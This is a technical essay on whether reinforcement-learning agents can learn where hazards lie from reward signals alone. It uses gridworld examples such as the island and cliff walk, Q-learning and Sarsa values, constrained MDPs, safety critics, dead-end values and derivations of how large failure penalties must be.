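# Can Reinforcement-Learning Agents Learn Where Danger Lies from Reward Alone?

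## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action. Designers who want the agent to avoid danger often subtract a large number from the reward whenever something goes wrong.

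*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test environment in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal cell on an island made of square cells. The robot moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down. It is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the attempt. Suppose the robot receives a penalty only when it enters the water. Its reward in a dry cell beside the water is then the same as in the middle of the island. Can the robot still learn that the shore is the more dangerous place to stand, and if so, from what?

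### States, rewards and Q-values

A state is the agent's situation, which on the island is the layout of the grid and the robot's position. An action is a choice the agent can make, which here is one of four moves. After each action, the environment changes to a new state and returns a reward. An episode is one attempt, from a starting cell until the robot reaches the goal, enters the water or runs out of time. When the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field.

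The agent's objective is the sum of rewards over time, which researchers call the return. From time $t$ onwards it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Distant penalties shrink by the same arithmetic. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and a cell two moves from the water is worth as much as a cell ten moves away.

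A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward, discounted as above, that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. To choose an action, the agent compares the four Q-values for its current cell and takes the action with the highest one. Researchers call this acting greedily.

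### Learning the values

The agent starts without correct Q-values and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments on the island, revises one estimate after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent was in, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest current estimate for any action $a'$ available in $s'$. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the fraction of that difference the update applies.

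If the move ends the episode, there is no future reward to add, so the target is $r$ alone. With a penalty of −50, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the robot's first step into the water from a given cell moves the estimate for that step to −5, and its second moves it to −9.5. The estimate comes near −50 only after repeated failures.

Estimates for earlier moves change later, through the maximum. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. The final move acquires a value of 1 in the first episode, the move before it rises to 0.9 in the second, and the opening move rises to 0.81 in the third, although neither earlier move earned a reward itself. A reward in one place can therefore change values elsewhere. A penalty spreads less readily because the maximum passes back only the value of the best next action.

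All of this depends on which moves the agent tries. An agent that always acted greedily would never revisit actions it currently rates low, so designers make it explore. In the most common scheme, $\epsilon$-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a robot with water on one side enters it on 2.5 percent of its moves from that cell, even if it would never choose to. Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the Q-values are held in a table, the learning rate decays properly, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. On the island, those actions include walking into the water from each cell on the shore.

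Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows another, more exploratory one. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy the agent is using, including its random moves. Sarsa, the best-known on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Leike and colleagues tested both methods in a gridworld where a robot on its way to a gold coin can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. Their Q-learning agent drank the whisky because its update valued the state after the drink as though the robot would then walk straight to the coin. The same agent with Sarsa's update learned to walk around the flask. Similarly, for an agent walking beside water, only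 an on-policy value includes the chance that its own exploration will make it stumble in.

A table holds an independent entry for each pair of state and action, so falling in from one shore cell changes only one entry. The agent has to fall in from the next shore cell to learn that it is dangerous too. Tables also can't be used when the state is a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target in the formula above.

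Because all states share those parameters, one failure shifts the values of states in which the agent has never failed. This helps if the network learns to treat all shore cells alike, but does harm if the values of cells far inland also fall. The convergence proof for tables does not apply to networks. A network can become unstable when it learns off-policy from targets computed with its own estimates. The DQN counters this by computing the targets with a frozen earlier copy of the network.

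A DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The DQN can therefore learn from the same transition many times, and the samples are less alike than consecutive moves would be. Only off-policy methods can use this old data freely, because earlier versions of the policy produced it. The buffer is finite. Leike and colleagues trained their DQN variant for a million steps with a buffer that held only the latest 10,000 transitions.

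### Hazards, failures and costs

A hazard is a state the agent should never enter, such as water on the island, a collision for a car, or a fall for a walking robot. A failure occurs when the agent enters a hazard. Hazard proximity means how few steps separate a state from a hazard. On a grid without obstacles, the number of steps is the Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical moves between two cells. Proximity differs from the probability of reaching the hazard, since a robot that stands beside the water and always steps inland is close to the hazard but will never enter it.

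Designers can register a failure in two ways. A scalar penalty is a negative number added to the reward, here at the moment of failure only. A cost is a record of failures kept separate from the task reward, in the simplest case 1 for entering a hazard and 0 otherwise. Costs belong to the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays within a limit $b$:

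$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen under the policy, and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. With a penalty, the designer chooses how much reward the agent loses for each failure and accepts however many failures the agent still finds worthwhile. A constraint lets the designer set the tolerable amount directly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained approach as the main formalism for research on safe exploration, though OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the announcement of the accompanying test suite, acknowledged that the field had not agreed on which formalism was right.

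The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. If a failure ends the episode and costs are undiscounted, a limit of 0.1 lets one episode in ten end in the water. Researchers who care about rare bad outcomes can constrain a measure of the worst cases instead, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes. The formula above also discounts costs, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 of a failure. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many benchmark tasks set the limit on an undiscounted sum over the episode.

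Moving the failure from the reward to a separate cost changes little for the robot on the shore, because a simple cost of this kind is zero in every dry cell, just as the penalty is. It makes more difference if the designer supplies a proximity signal, which is any input, reward term or prediction that indicates how near a hazard is before the agent fails. The original island included one, a reading of the robot's current distance from the water.

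### One claim and three questions

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DQN without a proximity signal gave uniformly low Q-values to risky and safe cells of the island. It concludes that reinforcement-learning agents cannot learn good representations of safety from reward signals alone. Flattened Q-values are so similar across states that they no longer separate safe from risky. The conclusion is broader than the observation, because flattened Q-values can arise in more than one way. The claim contains three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

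*Is the information in the reward?* An algorithm can tell two islands apart by reward only if some sequence of moves earns different rewards on them. When the water is placed differently, such a sequence exists, because it ends in the water on one island and stays dry on the other. An agent that stored its whole history could count back from each failure and label every cell on the way with its number of steps to the water. Mani and colleagues' remedy, a network they call a steps-to-cost model, learns from labels of this kind. It needs no map of the hazards, only the agent's experience and some mark of when a failure occurred. Their result is therefore hard to read as proof that the information is missing, at least for hazards the agent has already met.

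*Do the learned values represent it?* The algorithm trains Q-values to predict return, not distance, so they may lack information that is present in the agent's experience. How closely Q-values should match distance to a hazard depends on the environment. Mani and colleagues concede that their distance-based measure would rate the start of a long one-way track towards a hazard as safe, because the hazard is many steps away, even though an agent there is bound to reach it. The Q-values for that state could be correctly low but give little indication of how near the hazard is.

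*Is it learned in time?* A proof about infinitely many visits doesn't help if the robot breaks on the first. Leike and colleagues' two agents both solved the island, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The opposite problem is an agent that becomes too cautious early and stops exploring, so it no longer collects the experience that would correct its estimates. Mani and colleagues favour this explanation for their flattened Q-values, so their evidence is more about timing than the wording of their conclusion suggests.

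### Safe behaviour without a representation of danger

Watching a trained agent avoid the water is a poor way to tell whether it has learned where danger lies. The agent chooses an action by comparing Q-values within one state, while hazard proximity is a difference between states. If we add 100 to all four Q-values of a single shore cell, the robot behaves there exactly as before, though the cell now looks like the best place on the island. To stay out of the water, an agent only needs to rank the step into it below some other step in each shore cell, and the cells' overall Q-value levels can be in any order.

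An agent may avoid the water without learning where it is. Mani and colleagues observe that on an island with a fixed start and goal, it can memorise one sequence of moves that happens to stay on land. They therefore built four layouts and drew one at random for each episode, which makes memorising harder but still possible, since there are only four sequences to learn. An agent can also stay safe by making no progress towards the goal. Their DQN without the proximity signal avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out.

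Conversely, an agent whose Q-values ordered every cell by its distance from the water would still sometimes fall in while exploring, because its random moves don't depend on the Q-values.

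## Theory: what a Q-value records about a nearby hazard

Suppose all the Q-values of the robot on the island are correct. How much we can tell from them about where the water is depends on how reliably the robot moves and on the behaviour assumed in calculating them. In simple cases, we can work this out exactly. If correct values differ little between the shore and the middle of the island, then finding similarly small differences in a trained agent doesn't necessarily mean it learned badly.

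### Reliable moves

Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, entering the water earns −1 and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and every move succeeds. As in Murphy's corridor, the best action three moves from the goal is then worth 0.81. A step away from the goal leaves the robot four moves from it and is worth about 0.66. These values are the same on the shore and in the middle of the island, as long as the water doesn't block the shortest route. A shore cell with water on one side differs only in the Q-value of the action that enters the water, which is −1.

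The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy it equals the highest Q-value in the state, so both cells have a value of 0.81. In a cell two moves from the water, even the individual Q-values don't show that the water is there, because all four moves end on dry land, where the robot has a better choice than entering the water.

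The full set of correct Q-values still shows where the water is. Every entry of −1 marks a move into it, so a program could find each cell's distance from the water by counting outwards from those entries. But the Q-values themselves don't contain those distances.

In the island experiment, Mani and colleagues plotted the Q-values of every action in every cell of one layout. The DQN that received the robot's distance from the water gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away, which they present as successful learning. If moves are reliable, however, correct values would be low only for actions that enter the water, not for every action in a shore cell. The DQN that did not receive the distance learned nearly uniform values, and its main error was that they were too low. The correct value of the best action in a cell is high wherever the robot can still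 reach the goal soon, so these values may be nearly as uniform as the second DQN's, but much higher.

A value can also vary with distance from a hazard for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Suppose the robot is in a corridor of nine dry cells, numbered 1 to 9, with water at position 0 and the goal at position 10. With reliable moves and the same discount factor, the best values rise steadily from 0.43 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 9. They rise only because each cell is closer to the goal than the last, and replacing the water with a wall would change none of them. Plotted against distance from the water, the values would still look like a perfect representation of danger.

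### Slips

To remove the effect of the route, set the discount factor to 1. With reliable moves, all nine cells are then worth exactly 1. Now let each move go the wrong way with probability 0.1. The best policy is still to head for the goal, but the robot may slip back into the water before it gets there. For a walk that goes right with probability $p$ and left with probability $q = 1-p$, the chance of ending in the water from cell $i$ is

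$$P(i) = \frac{(q/p)^i - (q/p)^{10}}{1 - (q/p)^{10}}, \qquad p \neq q.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the ratio $q/p$ is 1/9, so near the water each extra cell of distance divides the chance of drowning, $P(i)$, by about nine. The value of cell $i$ is the chance of reaching the goal minus the chance of drowning, or $1 - 2P(i)$.

If the robot instead moves left or right at random with equal probability, the formula no longer applies, but the answer is simpler. Each cell's value is the average of its two neighbours' values:

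$$V(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(i-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(i+1).$$

Only a straight line satisfies this in every cell. It has to run from −1 at the water to +1 at the goal, so $V(i) = 2i/10 - 1$. The chance of reaching the goal from cell $i$ is $i/10$.

| Behaviour in the corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 5 | Cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, never slips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads for the goal, slips on 10% of moves | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
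| Moves at random | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

For the random walker, value rises by 0.2 with every step away from the water, although no dry cell has a reward of its own. For the competent robot that sometimes slips, the water affects the values of the nearest cell or two and has almost no effect on the third. A nearby hazard affects a cell's value only to the extent that the agent might still fail from that cell, and a capable agent that can correct one slip before the next rarely fails.

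A learning agent can acquire such graded values from a reward given only at the end. A standard textbook exercise uses a random walk over five cells, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, so the true values run from 1/6 to 5/6. An on-policy method starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every cell. In the textbook's example run, the first episode changes only the leftmost cell's estimate, and after 100 episodes all five estimates are close to the true values. However, the walker never changes its behaviour, so it keeps visiting every cell, unlike an agent that has become too cautious.

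### Equal values, unequal danger

The walker in the corridor always ends at the goal or in the water, but most tasks can also end when time runs out. If a timeout gives a reward of 0, the other rewards stay at +1 and −1, and there is no discounting, two states can have the same value but different risks of entering the hazard. A state with a 65 percent chance of reaching the goal and a 35 percent chance of entering the hazard has a value of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A state with a 30 percent chance of reaching the goal, a 70 percent chance of timing out and no chance of entering the hazard also has a value of 0.30.

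In general, $V = p_{\text{goal}} - p_{\text{hazard}}$, so $V$ alone cannot determine both probabilities. For example, a value of 0.30 is compatible with any probability of reaching the hazard from 0 to 35 percent. A larger penalty gives the hazard probability more weight but doesn't remove the ambiguity. An agent that only maximises return doesn't need to distinguish between states with the same value, because their expected return is the same.

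Mixing task and hazard in one number can even put states in the wrong order of danger. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers tasks with costs in place of rewards, where the agent pays a penalty $D$ on reaching a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. Imagine a state with one available action. The action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise ends in the dead end. The expected total cost is

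$$\epsilon(D+1) + (1-\epsilon)D = D + \epsilon.$$

With $D = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the state has a cost of 10.1 and the dead end has a cost of 10, so the state looks worse than the dead end even though the agent might still reach the goal from it. Raising $D$ doesn't help, because in this construction the action's cost rises too and the excess stays at $\epsilon$. For infinite penalties, the same work replaces the single total with an ordered comparison. The agent first maximises its probability of reaching the goal, then compares costs only among policies that tie on that probability.

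### Random behaviour and good behaviour

An action's value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. This dependence is large in the Risky Corridor, a two-step task from *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026). The agent first chooses between a safe and a risky action. The safe action gives a reward of 3 and leads to a final reward of 1, for a total of 4. The risky action gives a reward of −20 and leads to a second choice, where one action gives 100 and the other gives −80.

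If the agent chooses at random at the second step, that choice is worth the average of 100 and −80, which is 10. The risky first action is then worth −20 + 10 = −10, compared with 4 for the safe one. If the agent chooses well at the second step, the risky action is worth −20 + 100 = 80. Both values are correct for their respective policies. A low value for a state near a hazard can therefore be accurate for an agent that chooses badly there, even when the state lies on the best route.

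Tabular Q-learning values the risky first action at 80, rather than the −10 it is worth when the second action is random, because its update uses the maximum estimate at the next step. With a learning rate of 1 and estimates that start at 0, the estimates for the two second-step actions are 100 and −80 once the agent has tried both. The next time it takes the risky first action, the target is −20 plus the larger estimate, or 80. This estimate is correct for the best policy even if the agent keeps choosing at random.

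An on-policy method has no such shortcut, because it averages over the actions the agent actually takes. If the agent picks the good second action with probability $x$, the risky first action is worth $180x - 100$, which exceeds 4 only when $x$ is above about 0.58. The estimate therefore recovers only after the agent's behaviour improves, but until then the low estimate discourages the visits the agent needs in order to improve.

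In practice the delay can be short. Deshmukh and colleagues ran three existing methods on the task (PPO, TRPO and AWR), which all score an action by its average outcome under the current policy. These methods at first became less likely to take the risky action, then more likely. They reached 90 percent of the best possible improvement over random behaviour after an average of 3.29, 3.13 and 2.09 updates respectively, with 32 episodes per update. The paper's new method, which evaluates both decisions jointly, needed 1.38 updates. All four finished within about 3.5 percent of the optimum.

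PPO needed more updates as the chain of dependent decisions grew longer, from 3.9 with four stages to 9.4 with six. The paper attributes its method's advantage to evaluating several decisions together. The results only partly support this explanation, because a version of the method that evaluated one decision at a time was also fast with four and six stages and slow only with five.

The maximum corrects for poor behaviour, but not for outcomes the agent has never observed. Suppose the Q-learning agent takes the risky action once and then picks the move that loses 80. Its estimate for the untried move is still 0, so the maximum is 0 and the agent values the risky first action at −20. The greedy choice is now the safe action, and the agent stays with it until random exploration sends it back and it tries the other move.

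A DQN's target contains the same maximum over next actions, so its values should estimate what the best policy could earn. The uniformly low values that Mani and colleagues observed are therefore hard to justify as a correct average over clumsy behaviour. They were wrong as estimates of the best policy's return, probably because of the data the agent collected and the parameters that all cells share.

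### The cliff walk

The two kinds of value can be compared beside a hazard in the cliff walk, a well-known textbook gridworld. The agent must get from a start cell to a goal cell, and a cliff runs along the direct line between them. Every move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent explores on 10 percent of its moves.

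Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which follows the edge of the cliff. Sarsa, which is on-policy, learns a longer path further from the cliff. During training, Sarsa collects more reward per episode because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off when it explores.

Like the exploring robot beside the water, an exploring agent beside the cliff steps off it on 2.5 percent of its moves. The expected loss is 2.5 per move, not counting lost progress, and the chance of a fall over ten such moves is 22 percent. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves to the whole journey. The detour therefore loses less reward on average if the agent keeps exploring, but the edge is the best route for an agent that never takes a random step.

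Exploration thus lowers Sarsa's values for cells near the cliff, as slips did in the corridor. If designers gradually reduce the exploration rate to zero, this effect disappears, and both Sarsa and Q-learning converge to the path along the edge. Whether a cell beside a hazard should have a low value therefore depends on the policy, so any test of a trained agent's values has to specify which policy it uses as the standard.

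### What an agent can discard without loss

If two cells have the same Q-values, an agent could treat them as one. Researchers call this state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman compared five forms of it in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the results. One form merges all states whose optimal Q-values agree for every action. Q-learning with a table of these merged states still converges, and the policy it learns is optimal in the original problem.

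On the island with reliable moves, this form could merge a cell two steps from the water with one five steps from it, provided both cells are equally far from the goal and the same moves lead towards it. The table would then no longer distinguish the two cells, and the agent would lose no reward. A shore cell would remain separate because one of its actions has a value of −1.

A coarser form merges any states that have the same best action and the same value for it. It could put the shore cell in the same group. Q-learning then converges only if the agent's behaviour stays fixed while it learns, but its greedy choices are optimal in either case. A still coarser form merges states that share only their best action, and Q-learning can then settle on a suboptimal policy.

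Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small gridworld that has a colour variable. The colour affects only how much reward one action loses, and that action is never worth taking. Merging states only when all their Q-values match preserves the colour, while merging states that share the same best action and the same value for it discards the colour. Water beside the robot's route is similar, because it changes only the value of a move that a competent robot never makes.

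These theorems apply to exact tables whose states have already been grouped. They show that optimal behaviour doesn't require a record of distance from the hazard, but they don't predict what information a neural network will keep. A network that receives an image of the whole island and has to handle several layouts must use the water's positions somewhere in its computation. Its internal layers can distinguish two cells even when its outputs for them are equal.

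### A separate value for the hazard

The agent can tell timeouts from failures if it learns a second value from failures alone. The reward for this value is −1 when the agent enters the hazard and 0 for everything else, including the goal, with no discounting. If failure ends the episode, the return is −1 in an episode that fails and 0 in one that doesn't, so the expected return is minus the probability of failure. The two states that both had a value of 0.30 have second values of −0.35 and 0.

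Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, develop the theory for the best policy, aiming to find treatments that doctors should avoid. The negative of an action's optimal value, $-Q_D^*(s,a)$, is the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can achieve after taking that action. It is the sum of three probabilities: that the action ends badly at once, that it leads to a dead end (here a state from which a bad ending is certain), and that a bad ending comes later despite the best possible choices. A state is a dead end exactly when all its actions have an optimal value of −1.

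The same work uses the value to cap the probability of choosing each action at $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$. If an action leads to a dead end or a bad ending at least 80 percent of the time, the agent then chooses it at most 20 percent of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea in Life-Gate, a gridworld with good and bad gates that end the episode. One region is a dead end, where the agent may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a bad gate. The hazard value was learned from a reward given only at that gate. Tabular Q-learning produced values that separated most dead-end cells from the rest at a threshold of −0.7, even though training stopped before the values fully converged. This counts against the broadest reading of the claim that agents cannot learn about safety from reward, because a scalar signal given only at failure was enough, at least in a small world with a table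 and a reward reserved for the hazard.

The agent learned the probability of failure there, though, not how close the hazard was. In a dead-end region, every cell has the value −1 whether the bad gate is one step away or fifty. In the corridor with reliable moves, every cell has a hazard value of 0, including the one beside the water, because the robot can always move away. An agent that moves back and forth between two dry cells until time runs out achieves the best possible hazard value. This value alone gives the agent no reason to seek the goal, so designers have to combine it with a value for the task.

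Discounting makes a Q-value depend on how near a hazard is. The safety critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) is a separate Q-function that estimates the probability of future failure under a given policy, with a discount factor that limits how far back the failure signal spreads. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where failure is certain on the tenth step has a danger score of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. A state with a 39 percent chance of failure on the next step and none later has almost the same score. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a certain failure several steps away from a less likely one on the next step.

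Mani and colleagues object to scalar measures of safety for a related reason. In their view, one number can't represent the immediate chance of failure, the risk further ahead and the uncertainty about what the agent will do. Their steps-to-cost model therefore predicts the probability of each number of steps until failure, up to a fixed horizon. This distribution would distinguish the two states above. It also depends on the agent's behaviour, since the model learns from outcomes under all the policies in its stored experience.

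### Agents competent at many goals

So far the agent has had one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many tasks. Their agent receives a goal along with the state. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one cell, then taking a certain action there, then ending up in a certain neighbouring cell. The number of sub-goals is the depth of the goal. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

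The theorem shows that the choices of such an agent determine the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. The error for a transition with true probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives a procedure for learning about the environment from the agent's choices. To find out how often a move to the left slips, an experimenter offers the agent two goals. Both require it to return to the same cell many times and move left each time. One goal succeeds if at most $k$ of those moves slip, the other if more than $k$ do, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter repeats the test with different values of $k$, and the value at which the agent's choice switches gives an estimate of the slip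 rate.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure worked even for agents that failed some goals completely. The average error was low and shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is strong evidence that agents without an explicit model can learn how their world works, but it applies poorly to the robot on the island.

One limit of the theorem is that it guarantees little about rare events, which include many hazards. With $n = 101$ and no loss of competence, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.5 is about 0.07. For a slip of probability 0.01 it is about 0.014, larger than the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without knowing that the slip can happen. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents, or agents with limited goals, need not learn low-probability transitions.

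The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. The cliff walk satisfies this because a fall returns the agent to the start. The island doesn't, because the robot breaks in the water and the procedure cannot make it step in repeatedly. Treating the reset between episodes as a move from the water to the start would satisfy the assumption, but the theorem would then apply only to robots that can carry out goals that involve entering the water. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments, but keeps the assumption about reachable states.

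The number of goals matters most here. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. They also note that the environment is fully determined only by the best policies for several goals. Research on value equivalence explains what a single task leaves undetermined. Two models of an environment are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they produce the same value updates for all of them. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that such models are functionally identical for an agent that needs only that set, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that a model learned on this principle can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

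A robot with one goal and a fixed start needs only one dry route, and every map of the island that keeps that route dry fits its behaviour equally well. If the robot can start anywhere, it needs a safe move in every cell, but those moves don't show which of the other three in each cell end in the water.

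## Theory: how large a penalty must be

In the corridor, a penalty of 1 was enough to keep the best policy out of the water, because the robot had nothing to gain by entering it. In many tasks, though, taking a risk can bring more reward. A car that overtakes through a narrow gap arrives sooner, and if the penalty for a collision is small, the policy with the highest expected return will include some collisions. The correct Q-value of the dangerous action is then higher than that of the safe one, and further training won't change that. The designer needs a penalty large enough to give the safe policy the highest expected return, and in some tasks a penalty of that size makes learning much harder.

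### When an unsafe action makes failure certain

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a hazard but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. An action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard or an irrecoverable state. Their main assumption is that the agent reaches a hazard within $H$ steps of an unsafe action. For the car, $H$ is the time it needs to brake to a standstill.

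Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an agent that enters a hazard stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. The best outcome of an unsafe action is the maximum reward for $H$ steps, followed by the penalty forever. An agent that takes a safe action can keep choosing safe ones, so at worst it receives the minimum reward forever. A reward of $x$ at every step forever is worth $x/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears in the value of both actions and cancels, so the safe action is certain to have the higher value if

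$$r_{\min} \;>\; (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H} C.$$

Solving for $C$ gives the threshold:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $0.99^{-H} - 1$. The penalty $C$ applies at every step, so a single penalty on entering the hazard would have to be $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times as large.

| Steps from unsafe action to failure, $H$ | Penalty per step, $C$ | Equivalent single penalty |
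|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The threshold grows exponentially with $H$ because the penalty arrives $H$ steps after the decision and the agent discounts it by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 500$, the penalty counts for only 0.7 percent of its size when the agent chooses the unsafe action, and the agent may collect full rewards in the meantime. The factor $0.99^{-H}$ doubles with every 69 extra steps. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the growth. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $H = 500$, the per-step threshold is only 0.65.

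If the robot on the island moves reliably, its only unsafe action is the step into the water, so $H$ is 1 and a single penalty just above 1 is enough. The difficulty of that task therefore does not come from a delay between the mistake and the failure. The guarantee only ranks safe actions above unsafe ones in the same state, so Q-values need not fall gradually as the robot approaches the shore.

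*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. A large enough finite penalty brings such an agent's best policy within any chosen tolerance of complete safety. As the penalty grows, the values of actions that give up the last chance of staying safe fall without limit, while the values of actions that preserve that chance stay above a fixed bound.

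Even an agent that knows the threshold will fail at first. Thomas and colleagues therefore train a model of the environment and let the agent practise in it for 10 steps at a time, so that many of its failures happen only in the model. Their program calculates $C$ from the rewards it has seen so far. In the theory, the agent plans for the worst outcome possible under its model, but averaging over several models worked better in practice, probably because planning for the worst hindered exploration. On simulated robot tasks, the method earned competitive returns with fewer failures than several methods that learn without a model.

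### When accidents are rare

The calculation changes when outcomes depend on chance, because a dangerous action may nearly always turn out well. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake. An episode with an accident has a return of $-r$, and every other episode has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes.

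If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the expected return by $pr$. When $pr$ is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can make up for its accidents by completing a few more manoeuvres. To keep the accident probability down to $p$, the designer therefore needs $r$ to be much larger than $1/p$. A penalty of that size makes returns extremely variable:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2,$$

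where $R$ is the return of one episode and the approximation holds when $r$ is large and $p$ is small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target accident probability of $p = 10^{-9}$, so $1/p$ is a billion. With a penalty of $r = 10^{10}$, accidents lower the expected return by 10, which outweighs any gain from overtaking. The variance of the return is about $10^{11}$ and its standard deviation about 316,000, although almost every episode has a return between −1 and 1. Estimating the average return to within a standard error of 1 would take about $10^{11}$ episodes.

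The agent would also go a billion episodes on average before its first accident. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used as a demonstration, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion episodes are nearly 800 years of driving. Until the first accident, the penalty has no effect on learning, whatever its size.

This result is compatible with the modest thresholds of Thomas and colleagues because the two concern different situations. The penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the risk, divided by the increase in the probability of failure. An unsafe action raises that probability from 0 to 1 in a deterministic world, but may raise it by only a billionth in traffic.

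### Policy gradients and Q-learning

The variance argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of estimating the value of each action. After an episode, the basic version makes the actions taken more or less likely in proportion to the episode's total return. A single accident with $r = 10^{10}$ therefore produces an update billions of times larger than usual. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average return, from each episode's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

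Q-learning avoids part of this problem. Its target contains one reward and the estimate for the next state, so it doesn't add up the randomness of a whole episode. Suppose braking too late at a certain distance always causes a crash. The target for that action is then always $-r$, with no variance, so tabular Q-learning can learn it from a few crashes. Accidents may still be rare, but only because the car seldom gets into that position.

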